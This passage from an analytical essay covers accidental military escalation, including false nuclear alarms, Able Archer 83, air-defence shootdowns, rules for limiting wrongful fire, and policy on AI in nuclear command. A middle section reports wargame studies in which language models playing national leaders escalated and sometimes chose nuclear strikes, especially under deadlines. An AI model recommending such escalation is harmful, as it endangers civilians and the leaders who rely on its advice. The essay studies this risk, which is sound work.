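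The United States replied that Brezhnev's message was "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under reliable control. Marshal Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, thought that the Soviet government had good reason to worry and that the US government was complacent about false alerts. He found the draft reply insulting, but Secretary of State Cyrus Vance had already approved it by accident. The Soviet government answered that it had not wanted an argument and that its concern was "profound and natural".

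The two governments quarreled over an alarm that both knew was false. But Brezhnev responded with a letter, and the published documents record no Soviet military alert. This is only weak evidence that the link was safe, because the alarm was brief and few aircraft took off, which gave Soviet commanders little to see and little time to react. A posture that lasts for days gives the other side much more opportunity to notice and respond.

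After the alarms of June 1980, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their own screens and start a chain reaction. A Pentagon official would not rule it out, but said he hoped the Soviets had "the safeguards we do". Soviet diplomats raised the June alarms with American officials. Secretary of State Edmund Muskie told the Soviet ambassador that human judgement had prevented any danger of war.

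### Able Archer 83

Able Archer 83, a NATO command exercise held from 7 to 11 November 1983, simulated the change from conventional to nuclear war. It concluded a much larger series of exercises, Autumn Forge, during which the United States flew 19,000 troops to Europe. Some historians believe Moscow, with Operation RYAN under way, feared the exercise was cover for a real attack.

The strongest evidence of alarm is that air bases in East Germany and Poland went on alert "for the first and last time during the Cold War", according to a CIA history summarised by Jones. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, had already seemed worried in June 1983, when he warned the American envoy Averell Harriman four times about nuclear war through miscalculation.

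American officials never agreed on what this meant. Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, concluded that the Soviets had not been "crying wolf" and had seen the situation as very dangerous, though perhaps without expecting an imminent attack. Fritz Ermarth, who wrote the CIA's first assessment, believed the agency knew enough about how the Soviets prepared for war to recognise that these moves were mostly for show. The CIA historian Benjamin Fischer called Soviet fears exaggerated but "scarcely insane", and found no evidence from the Kremlin that leaders had expected war that month.

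Several senior Soviet officials later said they had never heard of Able Archer, but they may still have known of the exercise, because Soviet analysts knew it as part of Autumn Forge. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev did not remember Able Archer either, but he named Autumn Forge among the most dangerous exercises.

The alert at the air bases suggests that some commanders took the exercise seriously. It doesn't show that the Politburo was close to ordering an attack, since a cautious air force might take the same step whenever a rival practised for nuclear war nearby. The escalation also went no further. According to the American intelligence review of 1990, Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief for American air forces in Europe, advised his commander not to raise the alert in response. The review attributed this advice more to instinct than to good information. If American forces had been under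 a standing order to match any Soviet alert, they would have given Moscow the confirmation it was looking for.

### What the absence of war shows

Horowitz and colleagues found that accidents have often raised tension without leading to escalation, which fits these cases. They also cite an article by the political scientist Dan Reiter whose title states that "preemptive wars almost never happen". If fear of being struck first were enough to start a war, more preemptive wars should have happened.

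One explanation is that de-escalation usually offsets the pressure. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) includes both in a formula for how a smaller war might draw in the great powers. The formula multiplies the rate of such wars by the chance that great powers join on opposite sides, the chance that this creates pressure to escalate, and the chance that de-escalation fails. If the chance of pressure doubles while the failure rate falls from 10% to 5%, the risk stays the same. But if de-escalation normally works 99% of the time, a fall to 97% triples the risk, and a historian would struggle to notice such a small change.

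Kempkey and colleagues argue that the Cold War passed without a great-power war because a high risk was managed successfully. They credit direct communication, decisions that took hours, the freedom of patrons to hold back when their allies fought, and nuclear red lines that both sides understood. Their explanation is plausible, though the great powers would also have avoided war if the risk had been low.

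Selection also biases the historical record. An all-out nuclear war might leave nobody to study it, so historians will find no such war in the past, whether the chance of one had been 1% or 50%.

This objection holds for the largest wars, but the record still has some value. A small accidental war or a near miss would have left plenty of witnesses. Even if half of all attack warnings that reached a president led to nuclear war, survivors could count the other half. No American president is known to have received a high-confidence warning, which is some evidence that such warnings are rare, but how a president would respond to one is unknown.

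### Where AI could enter the loop

Software that classifies sensor data affects the first step by helping determine how often A raises a false alarm and how large the alarm is. A good classifier would reduce both, but a bad one could create errors that a second sensor wouldn't correct if the same software processed data from both sensors. In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues thought machine learning was too immature for nuclear operations, partly because an opponent could feed a neural network false data that it would misclassify with high confidence. AI has become far more capable since then, but developers still have no recordings of real nuclear attacks to train it on.

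AI could also estimate the threat level, as the computer model behind Operation RYAN was meant to do, and its estimate would affect how strongly A reacts to B. Software that treats B's alert as independent evidence, without allowing for the possibility that A caused it, would have the double counting built in. But a program could also check for this mistake by comparing the timing of B's movements with A's own, perhaps more reliably than a tired officer.

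If both sides used an adviser that recommends responses, the advice could change both a and b. When each is 0.95, their product is 0.90 and the loop fades. Advice that made each side respond 10% more strongly would raise the product to 1.09, and the loop would grow.

Finally, a machine could respond without human approval, which would fix the response in advance and shorten each exchange. If ab is 1.2, the latest rise after ten exchanges is about six times as large as the first. Officials have ten days to telephone the other side if they confer for a day before each response, but only ten minutes if machines respond within a minute. Horowitz and colleagues point out that automation can also save time for people when it processes information faster and leaves the decision to them.

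### Wargames with language models

Most of the experimental evidence concerns advice. Researchers have asked large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to play national leaders in a crisis. The best-known early study is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In each simulation, eight copies of one model played eight invented countries for 14 days, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers ran each of five models ten times from each of three starting situations.

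All five models escalated at first, and none showed a significant move toward de-escalation over the two weeks. Nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 from a neutral start. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched one, but a version of GPT-4 without safety training launched nuclear attacks in about 7% of its actions.

Perceived threat had little effect. Average escalation scores were only about one or two points higher when the simulation began just after an invasion, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. When it began after a cyberattack, three of the five models scored lower than they had from the neutral start. But only one of the eight countries had been attacked in each case, so most players faced no direct threat, and all five models are now obsolete.

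In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 in 21 games between two nuclear powers. On every turn each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Payne scored the more aggressive options from 0 to 1,000, with nuclear threats starting at 125 and the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the scores.

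| Model | Reached tactical nuclear use | Reached threats of strategic attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2, one of the three models, escalated much further in games with deadlines. The median of its highest escalation level was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a time limit. It reached tactical nuclear use in one of its six open-ended appearances and in all eight with a deadline. Claude's median stayed near 850 in both kinds of game. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed.

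The games also included accidents, in which the program occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened this way, after it had chosen a large nuclear campaign in one game and a final nuclear warning in the other. Those choices were already so close to all-out war that one accident was enough to cause it.

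Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. These results resemble a loop in which both sides respond strongly, though the 25% covers all nuclear-level actions, not only accidents.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger and simpler test. It gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8% and 23% of the time. They chose to use them in fewer than 2% of answers.

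Some of the questions included two extra sentences, which said that the crisis endangered the state's survival and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. Adding them raised the rate of nuclear choices by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models. Because the two sentences always appeared together, the increase may have come as much from the suggestion of a strike as from the threat. The country the model was advising had a larger effect. The average rate was 31% when models advised North Korea and about 10% when they advised the United States.

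The answers were also unstable. When the researchers asked a model the same escalation question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Two officers who asked the same model the same question could get very different recommendations.

A third recent experiment is closer to Schelling's problem. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had pairs of models repeatedly choose, at the same time, whether to attack or do nothing. War broke out in 65% of games. The figure rose to 81% with three players and to 100% when the players knew the game would last exactly ten rounds. It fell to 42.5% when they could send each other messages, even though they were free to break their promises.

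The effect of messages is encouraging for hotlines, but the game differs from Schelling's, in which the homeowner and burglar both prefer that nobody shoots. Chupilkin told the models that the best outcome was to attack a passive opponent, so a model could attack for gain as well as to protect itself. Most of the wars in the basic game also began in the first round, before either player could react to the other.

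### From simulated play to real systems

GPT-5.2 was tested in both Payne's games and the multiple-choice benchmark by Jensen and colleagues. It reached tactical nuclear use in all of Payne's games with a deadline, but almost never chose nuclear use in the benchmark. The test format evidently affects the model's choices a great deal, so neither rate is a forecast of what it would recommend in a command post.

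Smaller changes can also affect how much a model escalates. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment by Rivera and colleagues with one small model, Mistral 7B. Asking it to consider de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57%, and reducing the randomness of its answers cut the score by 48%. They see this as a reason not to restrict such systems yet. But if fewer than 50 words can reduce escalation, a differently worded instruction might increase it, and a military staff under threat might well write such an instruction. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the countries that escalated less achieved their goals.

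The language a model reasons in can also affect its recommendation. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the same crisis history and varied only the language in which they chose the last move. According to Jensen and colleagues, some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several of the models had refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use and engaged only when the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game, so they may not respond the same way to a real launch decision.

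Few of these studies compare models with people. Payne describes an earlier experiment by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Without more such comparisons, it is hard to tell how much of the escalation comes from the models and how much from games that reward it.

The experiments give good reason to distrust safety tests run only under calm conditions. Anyone who had seen GPT-5.2 only in Payne's open-ended games would have thought it timid. A military that wants an AI adviser for crises would need to test it under deadlines and apparent threats, using its real instructions and data.

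### AI in missile warning and nuclear command

Little public information exists about AI in real warning and command systems. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes American early warning as semi-automated in how it detects and tracks possible launches. The United States is modernising its nuclear command and communications, and Agahi writes that AI could improve how the system processes, checks and presents information.

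Missile defence seems to be moving faster. In September 2026 the Pentagon was looking for AI to identify missile and space threats (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*). Senior officers also want AI to play a key role in the command system for Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield (Aviation Week, *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*). These are plans and requests, not evidence of working systems. A mistaken interceptor launch would be far less serious than a mistaken nuclear launch.

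American officials already use language models for some national security work, according to Elbaum and Panter, and developers are building tools to help senior officials plan for crises and compare responses. No public evidence shows that such a tool advises anyone on nuclear launch, but one might still influence a launch decision by shaping the intelligence summary that a president reads before deciding.

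Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) questions whether every nuclear power would keep to this, and suggests that automatic launch might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. It cites the Soviet Perimeter system as a precedent. But officers apparently kept the final decision, so Perimeter is a better precedent for partial automation than for fully automatic launch.

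## Ways to limit the harm, and what they cost

Most ways of keeping a force from firing on a false alarm also make it slower to respond or more sceptical of warnings, so some real attacks get through. The deaths aboard USS Stark show how dangerous waiting can be. Better identification avoids this trade-off because it reduces both mistaken shots and missed attacks, and building forces that can survive an attack makes waiting less dangerous. But both are expensive and take years.

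### Preparing first and firing last

Authority can widen in stages as the alert level rises. At the first sign of danger, crews go to their aircraft and radars switch on. Permission to fire without asking comes last, when the evidence is much better. Strategic Air Command's bombers followed this pattern in June 1980, when a faulty chip led crews to start their engines and then shut them down. Hart and Goldwater thought the command needed authority to take such "modest steps" early. Sending the bombers to attack would have required many more steps, all controlled by senior leaders.

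Widening authority in stages should cause few additional missed attacks, since a force that has already prepared can react faster. But the preparations must be as reversible as they appear. Readying the Patriot launchers in 2003 should have been only a preparation, but because the battery was in automatic mode, the launchers fired. Staged authority would have saved the F/A-18's pilot only if the battery had stayed in semi-automatic mode until somebody decided to shoot.

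A step that one side can easily reverse may still alarm the other. Bombers running their engines on the ground are harder to detect than bombers in the air, so they are less likely to prompt the other side to raise its own alert. It is encouraging that the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 led to nothing irreversible, but because no attack came, we don't know whether the bombers would have escaped in time.

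### Holding the evidence rule steady

A commander can raise readiness without accepting weaker evidence. In air defence, that means keeping batteries at weapons tight and leaving the criteria for declaring a target hostile unchanged. In nuclear warning, it means still requiring two kinds of sensor and not accepting intelligence in place of either.

In the earlier example with two invented sensors, keeping the two-sensor rule in a crisis prevents a roughly 2,000-fold rise in false high-confidence warnings, but it leaves nearly 10% of attacks without such a warning. It also delays the warning by the minutes radar needs to confirm a launch. In its 2011 instruction, Strategic Command accepted that delay for attacks on North America.

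Ignoring intelligence altogether would waste useful information. Analysts could instead report how much a crisis raises the odds of an attack and which sources they used. If their estimate came from the radar data already on an officer's screen, the officer would then know not to count that data twice.

Intelligence can also justify a stricter rule, such as the narrower missile criteria that the British inquiry called for in Patriot. Those criteria might have saved the Tornado's crew, but Patriot might then have failed to recognise a missile that intelligence analysts had overlooked.

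### Separating assessment from response

In 1980, NORAD judged whether an attack was under way, and Strategic Air Command controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Many officials wanted to put the whole warning mission under one commander, and Strategic Air Command was an obvious candidate. Senators Hart and Goldwater recommended keeping assessment and response separate. Everyone they asked agreed, because both jobs would have to be done at a moment of extreme tension and would require different judgements. But the senators admitted there had been "little or no formal study" of the question and called for more.

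The case for separating the judging of warnings from command of the bombers is plausible, because an officer who may lose the bombers by waiting has a strong reason to believe a warning. But separation did not prevent the bomber alert of June 1980, because the bomber command acted on its own screen after NORAD had said that its sensors detected nothing. A rule change later that year addressed that problem more directly by requiring the duty officer to compare sources first.

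The assessor also needs independent information. The task force commander who approved USS Vincennes's shot knew only what Vincennes had told him. A ship outside the fight, as USS Sides was, could check each identification and report any doubts. This would delay the shot by the length of a radio call, which is probably acceptable for an airliner 20 miles away but not for a missile seconds from impact.

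### Authority that expires

Wide authority can outlast the danger that justified it, especially if a battery loses contact with headquarters while at weapons free. Under an expiry rule, the battery would return to weapons tight after a set time, perhaps an hour, unless a commander renewed the order. A second rule could narrow authority when the IFF set, the data link or a radar failed, because the crew would have worse evidence. That second rule might have prevented USS Gettysburg's shots at two American jets in 2024, but only if the new shift had known its IFF system was faulty.

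American policy already limits individual engagements in a similar way. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires a weapon to complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from an operator. The directive does not limit how long a battery may keep wider authority.

If a battery's authority narrows when communications fail, an enemy could jam its radio before attacking. One compromise is to narrow authority over aircraft, which usually leave time to ask for permission, while letting the battery keep firing at ballistic missiles. Even a strict rule may fail under stress. Iranian procedure already forbade the operator in Tehran to fire without an order, but he fired when nobody answered. Renewals can also become routine, and a tired officer may extend weapons-free status every hour without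 reconsidering it.

The dilemma is harder in nuclear warning. Barrett imagines a Russian satellite that detects flares near American missile fields and is then destroyed by space debris. Officers would have to decide whether the flares were missiles and whether the satellite was sabotaged. They might count the loss as a sign of attack if they followed NORAD's old crisis practice, but under a narrowing rule they would demand more evidence before acting, even though a real attacker might also begin by destroying satellites.

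The nearest thing to a trial was the Air Force's ban on Patriot fire in 2003, but no attack tested it.

### One battery over a day of raids

An invented example shows how a fixed evidence rule and expiring authority might work. A battery goes to weapons free at 06:00, when the first raid begins, and stays there until midnight. Four one-hour raids bring ten attackers each, and four more attackers arrive between raids. Ten unidentified but harmless aircraft pass every hour, 180 in all.

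Without either remedy, the crew uses the tense-day threshold from the earlier signal-detection example, with d′ = 3. It judges 7.1% of harmless aircraft and 94% of attackers hostile, and fires at 90% of the tracks it judges hostile.

Under the fixed rule, the crew treats a track as hostile only if the evidence is at least ten times as likely to come from an attacker as from a harmless aircraft. The crew mistakes only 1.2% of harmless aircraft for attackers, but recognises just 77% of attackers. With expiring authority, the crew keeps the lower threshold but must ask headquarters for permission to fire between raids. Headquarters approves 10% of requests to fire at harmless aircraft. For attackers, it approves 60% of requests in time for the crew to act.

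The last column shows that if the warning were false, the wider authority would expire after the first hour.

| Rules | Wrongful shots | Attackers not fired at, out of 44 | Wrongful shots if no raid came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither remedy | 11.6 | 6.9 | 11.6 |
| Fixed evidence rule | 1.9 | 13.6 | 1.9 |
| Expiring authority | 3.6 | 8.0 | 1.9 |
| Both | 0.6 | 14.5 | 0.3 |

Expiring authority prevents eight wrongful shots but lets through about one more attacker. That is worthwhile unless a missed attacker is more than about seven times as bad as a wrongful shot. The fixed rule prevents nearly ten wrongful shots but lets through almost seven more attackers, so it is worthwhile only if a missed attacker is less than about 1.4 times as bad as a wrongful shot. Adding the fixed rule to expiring authority is worthwhile only if a wrongful shot is at least twice as bad as a missed attacker. That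 might be true if the harmless aircraft were airliners and the attackers were small drones.

When the warning is false, both remedies prevent most of the wrongful shots, and they can't let an attacker through because there are none. Their value therefore depends partly on how often alerts are justified.

These results also depend on when the attackers arrive. If 20 of the 44 had arrived between raids, expiry would have let through nearly six more attackers instead of one. And if the fixed rule had used the quiet-day threshold, the crew would have failed to fire at about 25 attackers.

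### Better identification

Better evidence can reduce wrongful shots without letting more attackers through, as raising d′ did in the earlier signal-detection example. Working IFF sets and shared air pictures might have prevented the Tornado and Gettysburg shootdowns.

The main drawbacks are expense and delay. Hart and Goldwater found that a typical upgrade to American warning systems took five to seven years, and that the equipment was usually out of date before anyone used it. But officials could move faster when senior leaders treated a problem as urgent. When NORAD's separate test facility finally got priority, approvals that normally took 12 to 18 months took less than two months, and the facility was partly working by late September 1980.

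A shared air picture can also spread an error, as the "F-14" tag on Vincennes's large screen did. If the display showed which sensor or person had supplied each label, the crew could more easily see when several reports came from the same source. The equipment also has to show the crew when it is malfunctioning.

### When human approval is a real check

A rule that requires a person to approve each shot would probably have given Patriot's crew a chance to stop the launch that destroyed the F/A-18. It would not have saved Flight 655, because the captain of Vincennes approved the shot. Hawley writes that American air defence has long required "positive human control" without anyone clearly defining it. In his experience, officials consider the requirement met even when there is little more than a "warm body" at the controls.

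An officer who must approve each engagement needs enough time to decide. If 30 missiles arrive over five minutes, one officer has an average of ten seconds for each. Hawley notes that in an attack of this size, an operator who trusts the automation too little may keep it from firing when it should. Requiring individual approval would then lead to more missed attacks than it would in a war with few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

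An independent source of information matters just as much. Suppose a computer wrongly labels 100 aircraft as missiles. If an officer with a separate radar recognises 80 of them as aircraft, the number of wrongful shots falls to 20. An officer who sees only the computer's labels has little basis for rejecting any of them. Horowitz and colleagues warn that in a crisis people may also trust an automated system over their own judgement, even when better information is available, a tendency known as automation bias.

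Training can help. After 2003, the Army began teaching Patriot trainees to question the computer's classifications and gave them practice with incidents like those in Iraq. Hawley thinks operators also need difficult, unfamiliar cases and years in the same job. When he was writing in 2017, the Army still moved them to other jobs too soon for that.

### Buying time

A leader whose forces can survive an attack has less reason to act on an uncertain warning. Barrett suggested that, to reassure Russia, the United States might consider keeping its missile submarines in waters that Russian warning satellites cover, letting Russia put launch sensors near American silos, and reopening talks on a joint warning centre. It might also consider using less accurate warheads on submarine missiles, or verifiably taking some land-based missiles off alert.

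These measures add little risk of missing an attack, but they have other drawbacks. Confining submarines to certain waters could make them easier to find. Less accurate warheads would weaken America's ability to destroy Russian weapons, an ability its 2013 nuclear strategy required. If missiles are taken off alert, putting them back on alert in a crisis could look like preparation for an attack.

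Mobile missiles and submarines may not remain survivable. Horowitz and colleagues note that machine learning could help an adversary find and track them, though using that information to destroy them quickly enough would be hard. A state that feared losing its forces this way might turn to launch on warning.

Advance notice and direct communication have fewer drawbacks. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of launches of intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles. But notice helps only if it reaches the people monitoring the warning systems, and in 1995 Norway's notice of its research rocket did not. Hotlines let leaders explain an alert, though a leader who expects deception may not believe the explanation.

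### Rules on autonomous weapons

In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed the January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons as the latest. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update it by 3 September. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) discussed the directive in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

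The 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires displays to show clearly which actions the operator must take and which the system will take itself. A Patriot console that met this standard would probably have warned the crew in 2003 that readying a launcher would fire it.

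The directive does not mention alert levels. Operators must follow the rules of engagement, which commanders can loosen as danger rises. Testers may also call for more tests of a new "operating state", which could include a high-alert mode, but the directive does not specify how much evidence such a mode should require.

The directive requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, but the deputy secretary of defence can waive this requirement "in cases of urgent military need". Congress has since legislated on notification of these waivers, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

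The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed further rules in June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), its draft defence bill would require ways for operators to stop a weapon and take manual control, and records of how the weapon selected targets. The bill would also create a database of failures and near misses, which could help researchers count the errors that crews avoid. But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the bill does not explain what human judgement would look like in practice. A weapon might therefore satisfy the rule even if its operator had only four seconds to stop it.

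Other governments use similarly broad language. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes Britain's standard as "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's as "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Neither phrase makes clear whether the appropriate level may fall as the threat rises.

### Commitments on nuclear decisions

Most commitments on AI and nuclear weapons concern the final decision to use them.

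| Commitment | Status | What people must control | Does it cover wider authority on alert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American guidance on AI in national security, 2024 | Rescinded in June 2026 | Actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions | Partly, because warning informs the decision |
| U.S. defence act for 2025 | Law, as a statement of policy | Carrying out the president's decision | No |
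| Senate committee's draft defence bill, 2026 | Draft | The decision to launch or detonate | No |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Political statement | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command, 2025 | Not legally binding | Command, control and communications systems that use AI | Partly, but it sets no standard of evidence |
| Trump–Xi talks, November 2026 | Spoken account by an American official | Military decisions made with AI | Unclear |

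The 2024 American guidance was unusually broad because it covered both the launch order and the information a president receives. The June 2026 memorandum replaced the policy behind that guidance. It does not mention nuclear decisions, though it orders a classified annex that might address them. The Senate draft would bar AI from deciding to launch, but the Arms Control Association notes that it omits a separate proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting.

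After the November 2026 talks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released afterwards included this agreement. Bessent's wording could cover air-defence batteries and warning centres as well as nuclear launches, but without a text it is unclear what "involved" requires.

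A country could keep all the commitments about the final decision and still lower its standard of evidence in a crisis. Its warning software might report an attack with high confidence after one sensor's signal instead of two, and its president would still make the decision personally. To prevent this, a commitment would have to specify how much evidence a warning needs at each alert level. Governments have reason to keep such details secret, because an attacker could use them to choose which sensors to disable first.
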